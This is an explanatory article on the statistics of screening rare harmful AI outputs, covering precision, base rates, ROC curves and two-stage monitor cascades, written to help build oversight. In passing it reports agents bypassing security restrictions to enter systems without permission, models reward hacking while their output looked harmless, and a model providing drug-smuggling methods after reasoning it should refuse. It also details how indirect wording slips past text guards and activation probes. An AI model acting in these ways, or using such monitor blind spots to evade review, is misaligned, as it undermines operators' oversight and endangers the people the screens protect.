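# Cheap Screening for Rare Harmful AI Outputs That Look Harmless

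## Why are rare harmful outputs hard to find cheaply?

AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on computers produce far more outputs, meaning single replies or actions, than anyone can examine closely. A very small share of these outputs do harm, and the companies that run the systems want to find them without paying to study all the rest. They usually run a cheap screen, which is a fast, low-cost test, on all or nearly all outputs. Only the outputs it flags get full review, which is a slower examination with more context by a strong model, an investigating agent or a person. Harmful outputs are hard to find this way because when harm is rare enough, even a good test raises far more false alarms than true ones. Their resemblance to harmless outputs makes them even harder to find.

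Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long a certain plant toxin takes to cause symptoms. The person could be a toxicology student revising for an exam or a poisoner, and the chatbot might give both the same reply. A test based only on the reply can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the asker's intentions.

Another example is an AI agent, a model that works through a task by issuing commands to a computer. Suppose the agent copies a customer database to another server. Exactly the same command can be a routine backup if an engineer asked for it, or a breach if nobody authorised it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring in October 2026 after agents in controlled research environments had bypassed security restrictions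 and entered systems without permission.

The poisoner's answer and the unauthorised copy are harmful look-alikes, meaning harmful outputs that the cheap screen scores the same as harmless ones. Full review could settle many such cases, since a reviewer can look up whether the engineer gave permission. But reviewing every output is expensive. At two minutes each, a million outputs would take one person more than 33,000 hours, or about eighteen years of full-time work. A strong model reads much faster, but a reviewer as large as the model it checks may cost about as much to run as that model did, and more if it also has to read the surrounding context.

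When traffic is limited, a company may decide to pay for more thorough review. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads the sessions of the company's own coding agents after they end, including the agents' reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's October design starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text, and uses more computing on cases that seem to need it. Some internal traffic skips the probes and goes straight to a model reviewer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes a similar sequence of probes followed by a larger model, used at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and at Google DeepMind for cyberattacks.

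### The four outcomes of a test

A single invented example can carry the arithmetic. An AI service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Its cheap screen flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the harmless ones. (The example simply stipulates which outputs are harmful. No real operator starts with that knowledge.)

An output that the screen flags is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is harmless. An output that the screen doesn't flag is a false negative, or miss, if it is harmful and a true negative if it is harmless. The million outputs divide as follows.

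| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 19,998 (false positives) | 20,078 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 979,902 (true negatives) | 979,922 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of all outputs that are harmful. Here it is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of harmful outputs that the test flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the test does not flag, here 979,902 out of 999,900, or 98%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, the 2% of harmless outputs that the test flags by mistake.

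Sensitivity, specificity and the false-positive rate are each calculated down a column of the table. They give the share of outputs already known to be harmful or harmless that the test flags or passes. An operator reviewing a flagged output needs precision, which is calculated across the top row. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. In the example it is 80 out of 20,078, or about 0.4%, which is roughly one flagged output in 251.

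The row below covers the 979,922 unflagged outputs, of which only 20 are harmful, or about 1 in 49,000. An unflagged output is therefore roughly a fifth as likely to be harmful as an output picked at random. But those 20 are a fifth of all the harmful outputs, and nobody looks at them again under this arrangement.

### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer by a shorter route. It is simplest in odds, the ratio of harmful outputs to harmless ones. Before any test the odds are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The screen keeps 80% of the left-hand number and 2% of the right-hand number, and so multiplies the ratio between them by 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. This factor, sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, is the likelihood ratio of a flag. In general:

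odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

In the example, odds of 1 to 9,999 become 40 to 9,999, or about 1 to 250. The probability is the harmful part of the odds divided by the sum of both parts, 40 / (40 + 9,999), which is about 0.4%, or 1 in 251, the same as in the count.

A likelihood ratio of 40 is respectable. The screen removes 98% of the outputs and keeps four fifths of the harmful ones. At two minutes per review, the flagged outputs would take about 670 hours to read, against 33,000 for the full million, or a little over eight hours for each harmful output found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what full review costs and how well it works. But almost all flagged outputs are harmless, so an operator who blocked every one, or suspended every account behind one, would be wrong 250 times for each time they were right.

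When harmful outputs are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, so raising sensitivity barely helps. If the screen caught all 100 harmful outputs at the same false-positive rate, precision would rise only from 1 in 251 to 1 in 201. Halving the false-positive rate to 1% instead would raise it to 1 in 126. For half of all flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 9,999, which at 80% sensitivity allows about one false alarm in every 12,500 harmless outputs.

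Precision therefore depends on both the screen and the outputs it checks. Suppose the same screen is run on a collection in which half the outputs are harmful, as a developer might build for a trial. A flag then raises the odds that an output is harmful from 1:1 to 40:1, so nearly 98% of flags are correct, although the screen's sensitivity and false-positive rate are unchanged. A developer who advertised the screen as "98% precise" would be reporting the trial correctly but telling customers almost nothing about its precision on real traffic.

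### Accuracy, thresholds and the ROC curve

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a test classifies correctly, is the least useful figure here, though it is the one people quote most readily. The example's screen classifies 979,982 of the million outputs correctly, or 98.0%. A program that never flags anything scores higher, with 999,900 correct, or 99.99%, but finds none of the harmful outputs.

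The reason is that accuracy averages sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate sets the weights:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

Eisenberg's *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking* explains that a medical test's accuracy lies between its sensitivity and its specificity, and that prevalence determines where. At a prevalence of 50%, accuracy is exactly halfway between the two, which would be 89% for the screen in the example. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, sensitivity has one ten-thousandth of the weight, so a screen that catches every harmful output is only a hundredth of a percentage point more accurate than one with the same specificity that misses them all.

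Most screens, such as probes and other classifiers, give each output a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which outputs are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also raises more false alarms. Each threshold therefore has its own sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the example's 80% and 2% are one such pair.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all the pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. A test that scores outputs at random traces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 1. The better the test, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area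 is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation.

An ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient but can mislead when harm is rare. A screen with a false-positive rate of 20% is already unusable, since it would send almost 200,000 harmless outputs to review. Only the far left of the curve, where false-positive rates are very low, matters for rare harm, and two screens with the same area under the curve can differ widely there.

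### Why people misread a flag

Many people confuse a screen's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, with its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Told that a screen catches 80% of harmful outputs, they will assume that a flagged output is about 80% likely to be harmful. The best-known evidence that trained people make this mistake comes from medicine. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, when deciding whether to take a tissue sample from a breast mass that might be malignant.

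Later writers usually retell Eddy's problem as one of routine screening. In the version in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015), 1% of the women have breast cancer, the mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 without cancer. So of the roughly 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, or 7.8%. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%, and he argued that they had confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test.

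A positive mammogram in this problem is about twenty times as likely to be correct as a positive result from the AI screen, even though the mammogram's likelihood ratio is only 8.3 and the AI screen's is 40. This is because breast cancer is a hundred times as common among the women as harmful outputs are among the AI's outputs.

Eddy's 95 is best read as a rough figure, since the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* calls his study informal. The error itself has turned up repeatedly. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, point to a small 1978 study in which most of the physicians, house officers and students overestimated what a positive result meant. They then asked a similar question about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive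 rate of 5%. Only 14 of their 61 respondents gave the right answer, which was 2%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

A much larger survey found a similar result. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners nearly the same question, about a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The correct answer was again 2%, but the median answer was 95%. This matches the test's specificity, which suggests that people answer with whichever figure looks like a measure of the test's quality.

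Presenting the same facts as counts instead of percentages helps physicians interpret test results. Hoffrage and colleagues describe an experiment on a bowel cancer test in which 1 of 24 physicians came near the right answer when given percentages, while 16 of another 24 found it when given numbers of people. They also cite a rise from 21% to 87% correct among 160 gynaecologists, but the Association for Psychological Science column attributes what looks like the same gain to an hour's lecture, so the format may not explain all of it.

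Even with correct arithmetic, people can misjudge a test result because they start with the wrong base rate. Morgan and colleagues described a patient to practitioners and asked them to estimate the base rate themselves. For breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman without symptoms, the median estimate was 5%, while the evidence supports 0.2 to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate was 50%, compared with 3 to 9% in the evidence. The researchers attributed most of the overestimation across their scenarios to the initial estimates. An operator of the example's screen would make a similar twentyfold error by assuming that 1 output in 500 is harmful when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Even after applying Bayes' rule correctly, the operator would expect 7% of flags to be right instead of 0.4%.

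## What can a cheap signal do when harmful and harmless outputs look alike?

A cheap screen uses some signal, such as a probe's score or the words in a reply. If that signal has the same distribution in harmful and harmless outputs, it can't help find the harmful ones. Every threshold then flags the same share of both groups, so the ROC curve is the diagonal, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 1, and a flag leaves the odds of harm unchanged. In the running example, a screen that used such a signal to flag 2% of outputs would catch about 2 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 19,998 harmless ones. Picking 20,000 outputs at random would be expected to catch just as many.

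### The lowest error any classifier can reach

On most signals, harmful and harmless outputs overlap only in part. Statisticians measure the effect of the overlap with the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with a given set of inputs. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same word-for-word reply about the plant toxin, and one of them is a poisoner. A classifier that reads only the reply must give all 1,000 replies the same label. It makes one mistake if it labels them harmless and 999 if it labels them harmful, so the lowest error rate it can reach is one in 1,000. More training data would help it estimate the poisoner's one-in-1,000 share more precisely, but would not tell it which reply went to the poisoner.

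The general formula repeats this reasoning for every value x that the input can take. The best classifier picks whichever class is more common at x, and its mistakes are the members of the other class:

Bayes error = sum over all x of the smaller of π × P(x | harmful) and (1 − π) × P(x | harmless)

Here π is the base rate. *BOLT* (2025) gives the equivalent integral for any number of classes. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) stresses that the overlap is a property of the data, so engineers who don't know the Bayes error may keep redesigning a classifier that isn't the problem. But the Bayes error is defined for a particular set of inputs, so new inputs can lower it.

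When harm is rare, the Bayes error is a poor measure of a signal's usefulness. Like accuracy, it weights misses and false alarms equally, and it cannot exceed the base rate, which is the error rate of a program that flags nothing. In the running example, a classifier that minimised total errors would ignore the screen's flags, because their likelihood ratio is only 40 and would have to be 9,999 for half of them to be correct.

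Measuring the Bayes error is also hard. In simulations with a known Bayes error, Wheat and colleagues found that the best estimator needed at least 1,000 samples of each class to bring its 95% confidence range under 5%, and 2,500 of each when the data had four features. The service in the running example would have to search ten million outputs to collect 1,000 harmful ones. Even with those samples, a margin of 5 percentage points would be 500 times the service's largest possible Bayes error.

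The idea has been more useful for sorting ordinary documents. In *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) treated a large language model's verdicts as correct and used its stated confidence to estimate each document's Bayes error. From these estimates they calculated the fewest documents that any cheap filter must pass to the large model to reach a target accuracy. For collections of about 10,000 documents and a target of 90%, the minimum averaged between 109 and 444 documents per query, while their two-phase method used about 1,600 to 2,100. The same calculation would give a minimum of zero for the running example, because labelling every output harmless is already 99.99% accurate.

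### Raising the share of harm among the outputs under review

A signal can be useful without identifying which outputs are harmful, as long as harmful outputs are more common among those it flags. In the running example, nearly all flags are false alarms, but harmful outputs are about 40 times as common among flagged outputs as in the traffic overall. Reviewers who read all 20,078 flagged outputs have 80 harmful ones to find, compared with an expected 2 in a random sample of the same size.

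This gain, often called enrichment, is precision divided by the base rate. It also equals sensitivity divided by the share of all outputs flagged, here 0.80 / 0.0201, or 39.8. By the second formula, even a weak signal can be useful. A screen that catches only 30% of harmful outputs while flagging 10% of the traffic triples the proportion of harmful outputs among those reviewed. Reviewers then need to check about 3,300 outputs for each harmful one they find, instead of 10,000.

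A screen can produce this kind of gain by recognising dangerous topics, even if it can't identify who is asking or why. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on a wide range of subjects. The probes did so almost perfectly, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz then applied the same probes, with the same thresholds, to 70 pairs of requests. Each pair shared a topic, but one request asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. The areas fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

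Within a topic, a flag multiplied the odds of harm by at most 1.5. An operator who blocked every flagged request would turn away most legitimate specialists. The probes look better for choosing what to review, since they flagged few of the 250 harmless requests in a separate benchmark. However, language models wrote the pairs, and how well the probes would concentrate harmful cases for review depends on how much real traffic concerns dangerous topics.

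### When only some harmful outputs carry the signal

The screen in the running example catches 80 of the 100 harmful outputs. Suppose the other 20 are look-alikes, with scores that follow the same distribution as those of the 979,902 harmless outputs below the threshold. To catch 90 harmful outputs, the operator has to lower the threshold until it flags 10 of the 20, which also flags half of the 979,902 harmless outputs. That adds 489,951 false alarms to the existing 19,998, so the screen now flags 51% of all harmless outputs.

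Past the first 2% of false alarms, the ROC curve is therefore a straight line to the top right corner:

false-positive rate = 2% + 98% × (sensitivity − 80%) / 20%

| Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Outputs to review | Hours at two minutes each | One harmful output in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 20,078 | 669 | 251 |
| 85 | 26.5% | 265,059 | 8,835 | 3,118 |
| 90 | 51% | 510,039 | 17,001 | 5,667 |
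| 95 | 75.5% | 755,020 | 25,167 | 7,948 |
| 100 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 33,333 | 10,000 |

Finding each of the first 80 harmful outputs takes a little over eight hours of review. Each one after that takes about 1,630 hours, the same as if reviewers picked unflagged outputs at random. The screen still scores the unflagged outputs, but a higher score no longer indicates that an output is more likely to be harmful.

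A summary figure can hide this. The area under the curve in the example is about 0.89, which most readers would take to mean that the test is good and that tuning could improve it. The shape of the curve is more informative, since a steep rise followed by a long straight stretch suggests that the remaining harmful outputs look like harmless ones.

Tied scores occurred in a radiology study described in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Radiologists examined colon scans and rated their confidence in what they found. They gave no rating to patients in whom they saw nothing abnormal, so the study's statistician entered a zero for each. A patient whose growth the radiologist had overlooked therefore got the same score as a patient with a healthy colon, and no threshold could separate them.

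Adding a second signal can require far fewer reviews than lowering the threshold on the first. Suppose another test flags half of the 20 look-alikes and 2% of the harmless outputs that the first screen passed. Reviewers would then find 10 more harmful outputs in about 19,600 further reviews, compared with 490,000 if the threshold were lowered to find as many. Whether such a test exists depends on why the harmful and harmless outputs look alike.

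A screen may miss a harmful output for one of three reasons. The text may contain evidence that the test is too weak to detect, in which case the operator needs a better test. The evidence may be elsewhere, such as in an earlier message, a tool's results, the account's history or the model's internal activations, in which case the operator needs a different signal. Or the record may not contain the evidence, in which case no screen will help. To find out which reason applies, the operator can mix some known misses with harmless outputs and give a careful reviewer only the information that was available to the screen. If the reviewer can't pick out the harmful outputs, the operator can then provide the rest of the record.

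### Evidence in the text that the test misses

Polite or indirect wording can hide a harmful request from a screen even when a person would recognise it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and prepared three versions of each that differed in bluntness. Language-model judges and human annotators confirmed that the intent stayed the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest form and 340 in their most indirect form. It refused 344 requests in their bluntest form but answered a softer version, and for 297 of these, two separate graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

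The screens caught fewer requests when the wording was softer. Karne tested four text guards, classifiers that label a request safe or unsafe, and set each to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. They flagged between 76% and 99% of the blunt requests but only 15% to 59% of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softer, each guard missed between 153 and 321. Even when allowed ten times as many false alarms, the guards still missed more than a third.

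Two activation probes and a related method, which read the model's internal activity instead of the text, still missed 259 to 270 of the 344. Karne traced this to the model's internal measure of harm, which falls when the wording softens, so a probe on the model misses the same requests that the model wrongly answers. Combining two screens helped little for the same reason. When Karne held the pair to a total of 1% false alarms, accepting a flag from either screen never did better than using the best single screen.

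Better training improved detection, which confirms that the evidence was in the text. Karne retrained one guard, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness. It then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the model answers, up from 24%. An earlier version trained without the harmless requests caught 98%, but raised more false alarms on harmless text. All these screens judged the request before the model had replied. A screen that reads the reply might do better, since the answer to a vague question can be explicit.

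Schwarz's probes had a similar weakness. They had learned to recognise broad categories of danger, so they did poorly at separating the two requests in each pair, which asked for different things in words that a human reviewer could tell apart. Even with new thresholds chosen on the paired requests, the error rate averaged across the two classes was 23% to 33%. Probes trained on matched pairs could tell the requests apart in all three models where Schwarz tried this. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites other work in which probes learned trigger words and failed on unfamiliar data. A developer should train on harder examples before concluding that a text contains no evidence of harm.

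### Evidence outside the text

The screen needs access to the engineer's instruction to determine whether the engineer authorised the database copy described earlier. More training on the command's text cannot supply that information. Conversations raise the same problem, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters take earlier messages into account because a user may spread a harmful request over several turns.

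Two harmless-looking inputs can be harmful together, and the clearest demonstration comes from models that accept images. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who sends a photograph of a dish and asks how to serve it. The request is harmless unless the food has spoiled. Asking for a description of the spoiled dish is also harmless.

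The researchers built 600 groups of four cases on this pattern. Each group combined two photographs, one safe and one hazardous, with two requests, one to describe and one to act. Only one of the four combinations was unsafe. A screen that uses only the photograph must give both requests about the hazardous scene the same score, so it can rank the unsafe case first in no more than half of the groups. A screen that uses only the request has the same limit. Probes with access to both ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups on Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% on SmolVLM2-2.2B.

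Each input is still useful by itself. In each group of four cases, a perfect detector of hazardous photographs would flag two, one of them unsafe, and so double the share of unsafe cases from 25% to 50%. Between those two, the photograph has a likelihood ratio of 1, so only the request can distinguish the unsafe case from the safe one.

Combining the inputs may not take an elaborate model. Zhang and colleagues also encoded the image and the request separately and gave a probe both encodings side by side. The probe ranked the unsafe case first in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups. This makes sense because adding a score for a hazardous scene to a score for a request to act puts the unsafe combination at the top. For this kind of resemblance, giving the screen the missing input matters more than using a more complex model.

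A high score on a public benchmark doesn't prove that a screen uses both the image and the text. In all five benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined, a classifier could predict the labels from the images alone. They then paired harmful and harmless requests with identical photographs, but a probe given a blank grey picture instead of the photograph still reached an area under the curve of 0.96, because the wording was enough to predict the label.

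Performance also dropped on new material. The probes in these further tests read only the image and used thresholds aimed at a 5% false-positive rate. On one benchmark, a probe caught 88% of hazards when many of the test photographs had also appeared in its training data, but 30% when none had. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another ranked hazards at close to chance, with areas under the curve of 0.48 to 0.67. Even when the researchers used the correct labels to choose the best threshold, average sensitivity was at most 15%, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the benchmark being tested. Changing the threshold can correct the number of false alarms, but it can't improve how well a probe ranks hazards.

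### Do activations contain evidence that the text lacks?

A model's activations are a good place to look for evidence missing from its output, since the model has already computed them and a probe adds very little computation. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared a linear probe on activations with monitors that read the model's reasoning as text. They gave harmful requests to open models that write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Each monitor then predicted from the reasoning whether the reply would be a safe refusal or a harmful answer. The text monitors included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, trained classifiers and seven graduate students in computer science.

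The text was often misleading. In one case, a model reasoned that drug smuggling was illegal and that it should not provide methods, and then provided them. People who studied 100 labelled examples did worse than people who saw none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The table compares the probe with the best automated text monitor on each measure, using one benchmark, StrongReject. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity (recall) at one threshold. The precision–recall area summarises the trade-off between precision and sensitivity over all thresholds.

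| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | Precision–recall area, probe | Precision–recall area, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the higher F1 on every model, but its lead is less consistent when measured by area under the curve. It ties on the 14B model, and the text monitors match or beat it on the two R1 models. These figures measure how well a monitor finds safe replies, in a collection where every request was harmful and up to three quarters of the replies were unsafe. They support the claim that a probe can get more from a reasoning trace than a text monitor can, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many harmful outputs a probe would catch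 among 10,000 times as many harmless ones.

A probe can outperform a text-only monitor for two reasons. The activations may contain information that is missing from the text, or the probe may make better use of information that is in both. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained monitors to detect when a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. One monitor used the activations from when the model produced the answer. Others used activations from the same model processing a transcript that had been paraphrased, reformatted or given an added system prompt. If the original activations held a lot of information that was missing from the text, these other monitors should have done much worse.

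The monitor with the original computations had the highest average area under the ROC curve in every setting, but it beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. Its advantage was larger when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. The researchers also added an artificial signal to a model's internal state and trained a monitor to detect it, which showed that activations can hold information absent from the text. For the behaviours they tested, though, a monitor could get most of the information it needed from the transcript.

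The balance may differ for other kinds of misconduct. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that when models exploited flaws in how their work was scored, their activations often revealed this while the visible output still looked harmless or ambiguous. A probe is worth trying because it takes little compute and can act before the reply is complete. But Karne's results and those of Oldfield and colleagues suggest it will often miss the same cases that a good reader of the text would miss.

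### Evidence that nobody recorded

A student and a poisoner may both have new accounts, ask the same question about a toxin and say nothing about their plans. A language model's activations can't distinguish them, since the model computes them from the same text. Schwarz treats harm as a function of a request's text, the intention behind it and its context, which includes whether the person has authority to act. A probe on those activations can detect intention and authority only as far as the text reveals them. Full review has the same limit, because a reviewer who reads the entire record will find no difference between the two users.

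Such cases limit what screening can achieve. If 5 of the 20 look-alikes in the running example were like this, a perfect screen with access to every log could find 95 of the 100 harmful outputs. It could find the other 5 only by also flagging the harmless outputs that matched them.

The operator can instead decide what to release to everyone who asks. Of the 1,000 people who receive the reply about the toxin, 999 have a legitimate use for it. Withholding it makes sense only if the harm prevented in the one bad case outweighs the loss to the other 999. That may be true of detailed instructions for a weapon but not of a fact in any pharmacology textbook. The operator can also give a general answer that leaves out details such as the exact timing.

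Sometimes the operator can require evidence that helps distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. A company can require an engineer to approve each database copy in advance, or ask users to prove their profession before they get specialist answers. A cheap test can then tell an unauthorised copy from a routine backup by checking for approval. Where such requirements are impractical, the operator can watch for later evidence, such as a message that reveals the user's purpose or a report from a victim. This may come too late to prevent the first harm, but it can still lead the operator to the account responsible.

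## How are a cheap screen and a full review combined, and where should the threshold be?

Operators usually combine a cheap screen with a full review through two-stage screening, also called a cascade. Outputs that the screen flags go into a queue for the reviewer, and the operator releases the rest without review, usually keeping a record of them. The reviewer decides whether each queued output is harmful, and the operator acts on that decision, for example by blocking the output or suspending an account.

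In the running example, the review queue contains 20,078 outputs, 80 of them harmful. If the reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it correctly flags 72 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 200 of the 19,998 harmless ones. About 26% of these 272 flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 0.4% of the queue. But the share of all harmful outputs that the system finds falls from 80% to 72%, because the reviewer clears 8 that the screen caught.

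### Confirming and rescuing

In this arrangement, the reviewer reads only the outputs that the screen flagged, and the operator treats an output as harmful only if both stages flag it. The operator could instead have the reviewer read only the unflagged outputs, to catch harmful ones that the screen missed, and treat an output as harmful if either stage flags it. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, call these the AND rule and the OR rule.

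Confirming raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, since the reviewer can only remove flags. Rescuing does the opposite, since the reviewer can only add them. The table assumes the two stages make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Outputs reviewed | Harmful outputs found | Harmless outputs condemned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 0 | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Confirming | 20,078 | 72 | 200 | 26% |
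| Rescuing | 979,922 | 98 | 29,797 | 0.3% |
| Review of everything, no screen | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The full review can find at most the 80 harmful outputs that the screen flags, however good the reviewer is. *Sequential Clinical Decision Making* describes a simulated case in which 240 of 5,000 patients go on to have a rare, serious event. With one pair of thresholds, the cheap first test discharged 80 of the 240 and the expensive second test discharged another 57. The system was right about 103 of the 112 patients it admitted, but it sent home more than half of the 240 who were in danger.

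Rescuing finds the most harmful outputs, but when harm is rare it costs nearly as much as reviewing everything, because the full review must cover the 98% of traffic that the screen passes. An operator can usually afford it only for a small part of the traffic, such as the actions of agents with access to customer data.

The screen saves money and also reduces false positives, as the last row of the table shows. A reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate who read all the traffic would label 9,999 harmless outputs harmful. Counting only the outputs that the screen also flags cuts this to 200.

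### The product rule

The figures for confirming come from multiplying the two stages' rates. For a harmful output to end up condemned, the screen must flag it and the reviewer must then agree:

P(both flag | harmful) = P(screen flags | harmful) × P(reviewer flags | harmful, screen flagged)

Suppose the reviewer is just as likely to recognise a harmful output that the screen flagged as one that it missed. The last term is then simply the reviewer's sensitivity. The same reasoning applies to harmless outputs and false-positive rates, so

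combined sensitivity = 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

combined false-positive rate = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02%

The likelihood ratios also multiply, as dividing the first line by the second shows. The screen's ratio is 40 and the reviewer's is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, for a combined ratio of 3,600. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become 3,600 to 9,999, which is a probability of 26%.

A cascade can therefore succeed where no single test could. A single test needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 before half its flags are correct, but two independent tests with ratios of 100 each combine to give 10,000. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* makes this case for tropical diseases, advising developers to stop pursuing one perfect test and to use a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one, as in HIV testing. It adds that the second test can be expensive because few people need it.

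The product rule holds only if the two stages' mistakes are independent within each group. Among harmless outputs, for example, a false alarm from the screen must not make a false alarm from the reviewer more likely. The stages can still agree more often than chance across all traffic, because both respond to harm. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers commonly assume independence within each group because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how the errors of different tests are related.

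### When the reviewer repeats the screen's mistakes

Suppose instead that the reviewer repeats half of the screen's false alarms. The reviewer then wrongly flags those 9,999 harmless outputs, plus about 100 from the other half at the usual 1% error rate. With about 10,100 harmless outputs flagged alongside the 72 harmful ones, precision falls from 26% to 0.7%. The reviewer's likelihood ratio on the queue falls from 90 to 1.8.

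Precision is still low if the reviewer repeats a much smaller share of the screen's false alarms. If the share is 1 in 100, about 400 harmless outputs remain flagged and precision is 15%. At 1 in 10, about 2,200 remain and precision is 3%.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the general formula, which adds a covariance to the product:

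combined false-positive rate = product of the two rates + covariance of the false alarms

When the reviewer repeats half of the screen's false alarms, the product is 0.0002 and the covariance is 0.0099. Almost all the remaining false alarms therefore come from shared mistakes, and reducing the reviewer's other mistakes would hardly lower the total. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models that judge whether an attack on an AI system has succeeded. It shows that two judges' likelihood ratios multiply, but that the pair performs like a single stage once the judges' errors correlate.

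Fanshawe and colleagues report a real case, a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If the errors had been independent, about 13 of these 129 patients would have tested positive again, but 63 did, close to the half supposed above. Ten patients had cancer, and both tests missed the same one. Together the two tests therefore found 90% of cancers, compared with the 99% expected if the errors had been independent, although ten cases are too few to settle the figure.

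Repeating a test helps less than expected because whatever misled it the first time is usually still there. Having a larger model reread the text that the first screen scored has the same problem. If a small classifier flags a harmless toxicology answer because of its vocabulary, a large one may well flag it too. The second stage needs different evidence, such as the student's earlier questions about an exam. For the database copy, a reviewer who checks whether the engineer gave permission will clear the routine backups even if the command looks suspicious.

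Shared judgement between the screen and the reviewer helps when the reviewer confirms flagged outputs but hurts when the reviewer rescues missed ones. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among cases that the first test caught and less sensitive among those it missed. Suppose the screen flags 80 of 100 harmful outputs and misses 20 look-alikes. A reviewer with an overall sensitivity of 90% might recognise all 80 flagged outputs but only 10 of the look-alikes. Confirming would then find 80 harmful outputs, instead of the 72 expected if the two tests were independent, while rescuing would find 90 instead of 98.

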